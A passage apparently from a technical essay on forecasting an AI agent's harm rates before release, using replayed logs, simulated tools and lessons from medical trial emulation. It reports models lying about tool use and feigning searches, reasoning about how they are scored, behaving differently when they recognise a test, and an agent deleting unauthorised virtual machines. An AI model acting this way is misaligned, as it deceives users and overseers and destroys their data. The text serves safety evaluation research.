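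The instrument gives the wrong answer in the approver example, even though the routing is random. Suppose the strict approver allows the agent to proceed in 1% of live cases and 9% of test cases, and the lenient one in 3% and 27%. The agent then proceeds after 5% of warnings under the strict approver and 15% under the lenient one, and the harm rates are 1.45% and 2.35%. Dividing the 0.9-point difference in harm by the 10-point difference in proceeding gives an added risk of 9 percentage points. The confounded log gives the same figure, but the true average is 29 points. Nine-tenths of the extra jobs that the lenient approver lets through are on test systems, so the estimate reveals little about the live systems on which the new agent would also proceed. Routing to a different version of the agent can also fail if that version makes more backups, because the backups affect harm separately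 from whether the agent proceeds. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* cites a method that combines proxies with conditions like those for instruments and reports a range instead of a single value.

#### A small randomised sample

The coin-toss test from the previous section, in which the agent proceeds in 15 randomised jobs, can also put a lower limit on Λ. Suppose five of the 15 jobs end in harm. The 95% lower limit on the risk is then about 14%, above the recorded 10%. If we ignore sampling error in the log, putting 14% into the formula for one decision gives a Λ of at least 1.5. The release limit of 3% corresponds to a risk of 15%, slightly above the 14% lower limit, so the sample is slightly too small to settle the decision by itself.

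The comparison is valid only if the randomised jobs resemble those the new agent will do. A cautious developer might randomise only jobs on test systems, where the risk is 5%, half the risk in the log. The estimated harm rate would then fall to 1.2%, although the true rate is 5.7%.

Kallus and Zhou ran an unusually large check of this kind using data from the Women's Health Initiative, which conducted an observational study of hormone therapy alongside a randomised trial. The two studies had opposite results for heart disease, as in the hormone-therapy comparison described earlier. Kallus and Zhou learned treatment policies from 48,458 observational records and evaluated them on 13,594 trial participants, using blood pressure plus an assumed benefit of treatment as the outcome. When that benefit was moderate, policies that assumed no hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody, while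 policies that allowed for some confounding did better. When the benefit was large, the policies that allowed for confounding were too cautious, and those that assumed none did better.

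## Running the new model on logged conversations

The methods so far use the old model's actions to infer what the new model would do. Developers can also test the new model directly by giving it the history from a logged conversation, generating its next response and grading it. They call this replay or resampling. A hospital could not test new doctors in the same way, by having them decide again on hundreds of thousands of past patients. In Landesberg and Narayan's test, scoring fresh responses was far more accurate than weighting logged ones.

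### Replaying one decision

Suppose the evaluator replays each of the 10,000 logged cloud jobs up to the second decision, then lets the new agent choose. The new agent proceeds alone after half of the 3,000 warnings, or in 15% of all jobs. Replay would reveal this dangerous behavior even if the old agent had never proceeded after a warning. In that case, weighting would estimate the new agent's harm rate at only 0.30%.

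When the new model takes an action that the old agent didn't, the log doesn't show how the environment would have responded, so the evaluator needs another way to estimate the chance of harm. This is a minor problem if a grader can recognise the misbehaviour in the response itself, such as a false claim to have searched the web. But it is a serious problem for data loss, because whether deleting a volume loses data depends on what the volume held.

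The logged situations also still come from the old policy. Even if the evaluator knows every chance of harm exactly, replaying the second decision gives

0.30 × 5.5% + 0.70 × 0.195% = 1.79%,

against a true rate of 2.10%. As when correcting each token separately, warnings stay at the old agent's 30% of jobs instead of rising to 36%.

The evaluator can correct this by weighting each logged situation by the ratio for the first action, which is 1.6 after direct work and 0.4 after a dry run. The 3,000 warnings then count as 3,600, and the estimate becomes 2.10%. But this again requires coverage at every decision before the replayed one, and in a long conversation the weights would be as unstable as before.

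### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues tested replay on a large scale without such weights. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that message and generated the next reply with the candidate model. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking then checked for 20 known kinds, and the researchers used the share of replies flagged as their forecast. After release, they ran the same graders on the new model's real traffic.

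They simulated only one reply per conversation because early experiments with several turns brought no meaningful improvement. Their rates are therefore per reply, not per conversation. If every conversation had ten replies, a rate of 10 in 100,000 replies could mean that up to 100 in 100,000 conversations contain the misbehaviour.

The data consisted of about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 produced 700,000 of them, and three earlier GPT-5 models produced the rest. Of the 20 categories, eleven covered disallowed content such as harassment, and the others covered mostly deceptive behaviour. One example is "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

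The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved their software and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, but the new forecasts came too late to inform the release. The researchers later corrected two errors in the comparison data, and both corrections made their method look worse.

The table shows seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

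| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

#### Forecasting the direction of change

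The simplest test of a forecast is to predict whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

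Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Replay's advantage in this test therefore comes partly from detecting failures that a fixed set of prompts never triggers. When small changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

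#### Forecasting the rate

Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

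The researchers had predicted that replay would beat this assumption, and it did not (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast *p* by

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

where *K* is the number of flagged replies among *N*. The score is lower, and so better, when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. Common misbehaviours influence it most. Replay lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and its error on calculator hacking then tipped the total against it.

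Replay was more accurate than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Assuming no change is hard to improve on when rates change little, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change. Replay also estimated rates more accurately than the challenging prompts did in six of nine categories. The evidence for that result is weak (p = 0.047), and the researchers don't treat it as confirmed because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

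According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The large errors matter more for a release decision. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The worst miss was calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. A developer who relied on that forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled.

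### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the test setup differs from real use or because the logged contexts differ from those the new model will meet. Let *r*(new→old) be the misbehaviour rate when the new model replies to contexts from the old model's deployment, *r*(new→new) the rate when it replies to contexts from its own, and *r*(new) its rate in real use. Then

*r*(new→old) / *r*(new) = [*r*(new→old) / *r*(new→new)] × [*r*(new→new) / *r*(new)].

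The first bracket is the error from using the old model's contexts, where situations occur at different rates than they would with the new model. This error makes the cloud estimate 1.79% instead of 2.10%. The second bracket is the error from the test environment. It corresponds roughly to a failure of consistency, because the same model in the same context behaves differently, or gets different results, during testing.

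Suppose the test setup makes the new cloud agent more cautious, so that it proceeds after 25% of warnings instead of 50%.

| Contexts | Setting | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The old agent's | Test | 1.11% |
| The new agent's own | Test | 1.29% |
| The new agent's own | Real use | 2.10% |

In this example, the environment makes the estimate too low by a factor of 1.6 and the contexts by a factor of 1.2, for a combined factor of 1.9. Williams and colleagues note that the two errors can partly cancel in other cases, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic.

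For GPT-5.4, most of the large errors came from the environment, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software used for real traffic, a mismatch they have since fixed.

The contexts caused less error, even though traffic changes a lot over time. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between consecutive models, though the largest changes came with new releases. Williams and colleagues sampled contexts from a long period and concluded that the most recent traffic might have been a better choice. The small error from contexts is specific to this test, because consecutive GPT-5 models are similar and a single chat reply affects what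 follows less than an agent's command does.

A developer can measure the environment error before release by replaying the old model on its own logged contexts, since the old model's real rates are known. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 for the GPT-5.6 system card and found a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some of the errors were small enough to be due to chance, but several were not. The developer can measure the error from contexts only after release, when the new model has produced its own contexts.

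### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition by having GPT-5.2 label transcripts of its own conversations as real traffic or a test. They also monitored its reasoning for "metagaming", or thinking about how its work will be overseen or scored.

| Transcripts | Labelled as a test | Metagaming |
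|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Six groups of traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76% |

The labels depended mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. A replayed conversation is real text except for its last reply, so it is unsurprising that GPT-5.2 labelled so few as tests. The metagaming result is stronger evidence, because it concerns the model's own reasoning while it answers. A monitor also checked the reasoning for explicit statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test. It found them in 0.018% of real traffic, 0.007% of replayed conversations and 27% of tests designed to detect scheming.

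Agents may be harder to convince that a replayed session is real. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, replays logged agent sessions without the user's computer. The model sees earlier tool calls in the history but can't make any itself, so the replay shows how an agent would reply in words but not what it would do. The missing tools might also make the model suspect a test.

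### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result affects what it does next. Letting an unreleased agent use live systems would risk the harms the test is meant to predict, and rebuilding every system as it was during the logged conversation is usually impractical. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' results. This simulator supplies the environment's probabilities in the g-formula, as a learned world model does, but it can look things up instead of relying only on training.

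They tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 replayed the last turn, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with four aids:

- the original session, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code from that moment, in which the simulator can run commands that need nothing from outside
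- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 judge the real and simulated versions of the last turn and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

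This doesn't guarantee accurate harm rates. The researchers adjusted the simulator over eight rounds against judges of this kind, and a result can look plausible but get an important detail wrong, such as whether a volume is in use. The misbehaviour rates are more direct evidence, because when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, they were close to those in its real internal traffic.

The original session is least helpful where the new agent departs from it. In the cloud example, the new agent might work directly on a job that began with a dry run in the log, and a simulator might still copy the logged result, whether or not that was a warning. Warnings would then stay at 30% of jobs and the estimate at 1.79%. To get 2.10%, the simulator must model the increase in warnings that direct work causes.

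#### Use in later releases

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published replay results before the model's release and warned that the estimates sometimes had "significant biases". For coding agents, the contexts came partly from GPT-5.4 and partly from employees' use of an unfinished version of GPT-5.5. Mixing the two sources should reduce the error the contexts cause. An even mixture would raise the cloud estimate from 1.79% to 1.95%. But the developer can get contexts from the new agent only after letting an early version of it work on real tasks.

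The simulation predicted more actions at severity level 3 for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. This level covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI found increases of a similar size when it monitored employees' actual use. In one case, the user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it cleared out three others without asking. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated session for the real one only 42% of the time, so simulations may have to keep getting more realistic as judges improve.

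The GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that, in a simulation of internal coding work, the model produced about 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol did on the same tasks. OpenAI treats such results as an extra signal about risk inside the company, not as a measure of safety for outside customers, whose work differs.

### Replaying recorded tool outputs

The evaluator can avoid live tool calls by reusing the tool outputs in the log. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose this method, called "mock replay", for agents that diagnose computer failures. The new model receives exactly the outputs that the old one received, and the evaluator compares the two models' conclusions at each step. The method suits questions about how a model interprets given evidence. Vispute and Kadam have not yet reported test results.

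Recorded outputs become invalid once the new agent does something different from the log. In the cloud example, it would choose the same first action as the log in only half of the jobs, and the same two actions in only 37%. Dropping the jobs that don't match would make the estimate worse. The remaining jobs have a harm rate of 0.62%, lower than the old agent's 0.70%, because the old agent was cautious and the matching jobs are mostly ones where it made cautious choices.

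*The Replay Gap* measures how quickly real agents depart from the log. The study ran two small language models on real software bugs. It stopped each run 30% or 70% of the way through and rebuilt the same state in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment). Either the same model or the other one then continued from that state.

| Model that continues | Stopped at 30% | Stopped at 70% |
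|---|---|---|
| Larger model takes over from smaller | 3% | 34% |
| Smaller model takes over from larger | 8% | 39% |
| Smaller model continues its own run | 27% | 63% |
| Larger model continues its own run | 74% | 86% |

Each percentage is the share of later steps in the original run that came before the new run diverged. After an early switch, about three-quarters of the runs diverged at the first action. The switch did not cause all of the divergence, since the smaller model often failed to repeat its own run even at temperature zero.

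The study also tried to predict the result of each switch from logged runs. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real result was a success. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. With only five such cases, and models that solved at most 3% of the problems, this is weak evidence about more capable agents.

The container method reproduced the original return code, which shows whether a command succeeded, for 99.99% of 11,702 logged commands. When the environment is ordinary software that the developer can copy, the new agent can therefore continue from any logged state with real tool results. It can even start each logged task from the beginning, in which case none of the situations would come from the old policy and replay would amount to a trial of the new agent on real tasks. Other people, live websites and customers' accounts are much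 harder to copy.

### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside auditors rarely have access to a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older models. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

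Auditors usually can't read a model's reasoning either, and some of the graders rely on it. When the researchers withheld the reasoning, the average error for deceptive behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

A follow-up with five OpenAI models had less favourable results. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates, with 95% of predictions within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six categories linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so they include little of the long, tool-heavy work in which agents go wrong.

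WildChat may be more useful for comparing developers, who can't share private logs with one another. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of its conversations and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For 11 of the models, they compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and found that 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both. Replaying everyday chats may therefore reveal something about dangerous behaviour, but the researchers point out that Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on common, minor failures.

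### Rare failures and new abilities

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then giving them less weight in the estimate.

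The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. The researchers calculated that a behaviour occurring in about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies would almost certainly appear at least ten times in their 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. They found no new kind, but this result depends on the automated audit catching anything that appears ten times. The evidence that it does is one retrospective test, in which the audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1. That behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was fairly common.

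More conversations don't help if the dangerous situation never occurs in the old model's traffic. If the cloud logs contain no database migrations, replaying them won't show what the new agent does to a database, however many times they are replayed. Williams and colleagues therefore warn that their results may not hold if a new model can suddenly do much more than the last one.

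## How such estimates have compared with later evidence

OpenAI could check its forecasts for GPT-5.4 against the new model's real traffic. Medicine has a longer history of such checks, because researchers can estimate a treatment's effect from patients' records and compare the estimate with the result of a randomised trial of the same treatment.

### Insurance records against drug trials

In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, researchers tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims (Wang and Schneeweiss, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). They translated each trial's eligibility rules, treatments and outcome into claims data and registered a protocol. They then matched patients starting one drug with similar patients starting the other, seeking balance on more than 100 characteristics recorded before treatment. They chose trials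 that claims data seemed able to imitate, so the results show how well the method works in favourable conditions.

The next table gives five of the results as hazard ratios, where a value below 1 means fewer bad outcomes on the drug being tested.

| Trial | Trial result | Claims, unadjusted | Claims, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| CAROLINA (diabetes) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
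| PRONOUNCE (prostate cancer) | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Adjustment usually helped. For two trials, the databases' results differed too much to combine. In the published figures for the other 30, the unadjusted estimate fell inside the trial's 95% interval 13 times and the adjusted estimate 21 times.

Agreement depended heavily on how closely the claims data could imitate the trial.

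| Measure of agreement | All 32 | 16 close imitations | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same verdict on statistical significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

Two unbiased studies of the same effect would pass the last test about 95% of the time, so the close imitations did nearly as well as anyone could expect. But the researchers devised their measure of closeness after the project began, and the overall correlation ranges from 0.44 to 0.86 depending on which one or two outlying trials they leave out.

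For a release decision, the error in an individual estimate matters more than the average error. The claims estimates were neither too high nor too low on average, and about 95% of them fell within a factor of 1.5 of the trial result. In the cloud example, the new agent's harm rate is three times the old one's. An error of that size could put the estimated ratio anywhere from 2 to 4.4. The developer would still learn that the new agent is more dangerous, but not whether its harm rate is below 3%.

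#### Why some imitations failed

The worst disagreement was in IMPACT, where the trial and the claims data gave statistically significant results in opposite directions. Unlike patients in ordinary care, trial patients had to stop their existing treatment when they were randomised, which may itself have made some of them worse. A developer would create the same mismatch by removing an old agent's filters on the day it releases the new agent.

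For SAVOR-TIMI, the researchers used a much cheaper class of drugs as a substitute for a placebo. They expected hidden confounding because claims data contain little information about patients' income. Three other trials started treatment in hospital. Claims data don't record drugs given there, so the imitations of these trials began at discharge and missed the early effects. Agent logs that start several steps into a job would have a similar gap.

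Wang and Schneeweiss also tested 35 control outcomes, for which they already knew roughly what effect to expect. The estimates matched the expected effect in 83% of cases, but these checks did not reliably show which main results were right. Five of the six imitations that failed a control check still agreed well with their trials, while the IMPACT imitation passed its check. A passed negative control is therefore not proof that a harm rate estimated from agent logs is right.

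The researchers completed the CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE estimates before the trials published their results, and both estimates agreed with the trials on every measure. PRONOUNCE was an easy test, though, because its 95% interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79 and almost any forecast would have fitted. Forecasts about agents are similarly hard to test when the harm is rare. One harmful deletion in a new agent's first 100,000 jobs would fit a forecast of 1 in 100,000, but it would also fit a forecast three times as high.

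#### A wider set of trials

Agreement was weaker when researchers looked beyond hand-picked trials. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation between their estimates was 0.58 across all pairs and 0.83 across the 62 in which the emulation closely imitated the trial. The emulated estimate was within 20% of the trial's in 59% of pairs. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* analysed 29 earlier reviews and found close agreement on average but "extreme" differences in 43% of comparisons.

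Some failures have obvious causes. In two emulations that drew on veterans' records, 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trials, and both results differed from the trials' by more than chance would explain. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a reanalysis of 29 RCT-DUPLICATE pairs, traced much of the disagreement to three features: treatment that began in hospital, existing treatment that stopped at randomisation, and drug effects that took time to appear. But in the wider sample, Wang, Tang and colleagues' best model based on design features explained only about 10% of the variation. An evaluator can use such features to spot likely problems but not to certify an estimate.

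Knowing the trial's result in advance may also improve apparent agreement. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, and researchers may be less likely to publish an emulation that contradicts a famous trial. The review cites earlier work by Hemkens and colleagues on 16 comparisons where the observational study came out before the trial. Those studies markedly overestimated the treatments' benefits, although many such studies did not specify a target trial. A safety estimate made before release is more like these early studies than like an emulation of a finished trial.

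These comparisons mostly test one decision, such as which drug a patient starts. The review lists g-methods for only ten of its 106 pairs, and half of the pairs used matching. The results therefore provide much evidence about confounding at the start of treatment and about badly measured outcomes, but little about weights multiplied over 50 steps. Fully logging an agent avoids the hidden confounding in doctors' choices, but removing it would not have prevented the errors in IMPACT or in the trials that began in hospital.

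### The AI Clinician

Sepsis treatment is closer to an agent's work because doctors adjust it repeatedly. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions. The policy recommends a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, every four hours for up to three days. The researchers sorted patients' measurements into 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations.

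They estimated the AI policy's value with self-normalised importance weights on 79,073 admissions from a separate database. On a scale where 100 means that everyone survives and −100 means that everyone dies, the median estimate was 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the AI policy. Taken literally, these estimates imply that the policy would cut deaths from about 22% to 8%. The conversion is rough, since 16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital, but the claimed benefit was very large.

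The researchers had built 500 versions of the policy and kept the one with the highest 95% lower confidence limit. Even if each limit were valid on its own, up to 25 of the 500 could be expected to lie above the true value. Testing the chosen version on a separate database was the right way to correct for this selection, but it could not remove a bias that both databases shared.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses. This is not independent support, because comparing matching cases with the rest can be just as misleading as replay. In the cloud logs, the harm rate is 0.62% in matching jobs and 0.75% in the rest, so the new agent seems to give good advice even though it is the more dangerous of the two.

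#### The zero-drug policy

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the original paper, a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anybody had a higher estimated value than the doctors' real treatment in most of the 500 versions. They argued that the weights caused this. Patients who die despite intensive treatment count against the doctors but have almost no weight in the estimate for a policy that would have treated them differently. A learned policy could therefore get a high estimate by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases.

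They also objected to the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and a doctor can restore it with vasopressors. The record for that step may then show a normal average pressure and a dose of the drug, which could teach a policy to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

Their own attempt to reproduce the method was less convincing. They used 5,366 patients who had received both treatments, one-hour time steps and their own model. They described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while their version of the policy advised no treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that an attempt with a different model and much sicker patients could not show whether the original results were reproducible,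 and that one patient's case proves nothing.

They added that this patient's doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, probably because of "external factors". That explanation is plausible, but it also suggests hidden confounding, because something missing from the record seems to have influenced the treatment and may also have affected the patient's survival.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the estimate for the zero-drug policy was misleading, because weighting evaluates that policy using only patients who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest. They argued that the AI policy did not have this problem because it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them (30% of the time, compared with 17%). This shows that the AI policy was not simply avoiding treatment, but not that the estimate for it was sound. Weighting would have corrected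 for the untreated patients' better health if the data had good coverage and a full record of how ill each patient was. Its failure to do so for the zero-drug policy is a reason to doubt its estimates for other policies.

An evaluator of agents can use this test by adding an obviously bad policy to the candidates. If the cloud logs contained no cases of proceeding after a warning, a policy that always proceeds would get an implausibly low estimate of harm, which would reveal the gap in the logs.

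#### How many patients supported the estimate

Komorowski and colleagues also said in their defence that they had limited the policy to treatments that doctors used reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time. But the average patient's record had about 14 steps. Even if doctors had followed the recommendation half the time at every step, only about one patient in 16,000 would have received the recommended treatment throughout.

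Second, a simulation of the doctors' policy gave a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. A model should pass this check, but the faulty regression for the cloud agent also passed it, and its estimate for the new policy was far too low.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues report that one sepsis policy was evaluated on 3,855 patients, but so few matched it that the effective sample size was only a few dozen. The calculation comes from their longer 2018 paper, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They also warn that early fluids can look harmful because severely ill patients may receive them earlier and still do worse. They conclude that such methods are most reliable for refining existing practice, because a policy close to the doctors' own keeps more of the data. Three of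 the AI Clinician's creators, including Komorowski, co-wrote the guidelines, so the two sides agreed on more than the exchange with Jeter suggests.

Komorowski and colleagues called their system a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and said it needed prospective testing. The dispute showed that retrospective data could not support the size of the claimed benefit, but it did not establish that the policy would have harmed patients.

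Estimates of this kind have remained influential. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of whether clinicians accept AI advice on sepsis, cites a possible fall in mortality from around 13% to around 5%. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tests how critical care physicians respond to such advice and compares their choices with what would happen if they always followed it. It too gives an estimated policy value from held-out records for the effect of the recommended treatments on patients. The treatment patients would receive also depends on which recommendations doctors accept, just as a cloud agent's harm rate depends on which requests a human approves.

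### What other intensive-care studies checked

The AI Clinician's evaluation was more thorough than many that followed the same approach. Of the 79 intensive-care studies that Smit and colleagues reviewed, 26 applied reinforcement learning to real patient data. Half of these compared mortality between patients whose treatment did and did not match the learned policy's recommendation, and nine relied on that comparison alone. Two did not evaluate the policy.

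Only 20 of the 79 studies reported trying to check for hidden confounding, and eight of those estimated how much bias it could cause. The reinforcement-learning studies had larger datasets than the studies that used g-methods (a median of 9,782 patients, compared with 1,498), but they more often failed to state their assumptions.

The review also shows how much the adjustment method matters. Sixteen studies reported two sets of odds or hazard ratios, one adjusted only for patients' condition at the start and one also adjusted for changes during treatment. The further adjustment reversed the direction of the effect in three studies, as it did for zidovudine. It moved the estimate towards no effect in eight studies and away from no effect in two, and made little difference in three. Nobody ran a trial to find out which estimates were right, but an evaluator who adjusts only for the type of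 task at the start of an agent's job should expect errors of this kind.

### Offline estimates and live tests in industry

Technology companies can often compare an offline estimate with a live test, because they can give a random share of users the new policy. Gilotte and colleagues used offline estimates to screen recommendation policies at the advertising company Criteo in 2018, and Egg studied this approach for payment processing at Adyen in 2025. According to *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, both concluded that offline evaluation should be used to filter out poor candidates or decide which to test first, and that it cannot replace the live test. At Criteo, a live test could take several weeks, so offline screening saved time even if it made some mistakes.

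Filtering candidates with offline estimates before a live test is less useful when the main concern is a rare, serious harm. If an estimate wrongly favours a weak recommendation system, the company loses sales during the live test and can switch back, but a wrongly favoured cloud agent could delete data. Recommendations and payments also tend to produce outcomes quickly and frequently, so thousands of successes can appear in a day. Those outcomes often follow a single decision, which keeps the weights manageable. These companies' experience supports using logs to reject candidates, provided the logs contain the behaviour that makes a candidate bad.

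The Wordle study is closer to the case of a well-logged agent. For the policy with slightly different training, the estimated score was 0.397, and the scores in actual play ranged from about 0.385 to 0.401. Coverage fell sharply for policies that behaved very differently, which supports the sepsis literature's advice to trust logs mainly for small changes in policy.

#### No estimator wins everywhere

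No single estimator was best across the controlled comparisons described in earlier sections. Doubly robust estimates, weighting alone, a learned simulator and fresh responses each did best on some measure in at least one comparison. Much of this variation depends on what the evaluator knows. Weighting works best when the old agent's probabilities are exact and its episodes are short. Predictions are more useful when the evaluator can model the environment well, and fresh responses are more useful when a grader can recognise the harm without seeing what happens next. A ranking of estimators from a simulated driving task may therefore not hold for the cloud agent, because a few logged deletions account for most of its estimated harm. An evaluator can run a more relevant comparison by extending the parametric bootstrap to several estimators and making the simulated harms as rare as the real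 ones.
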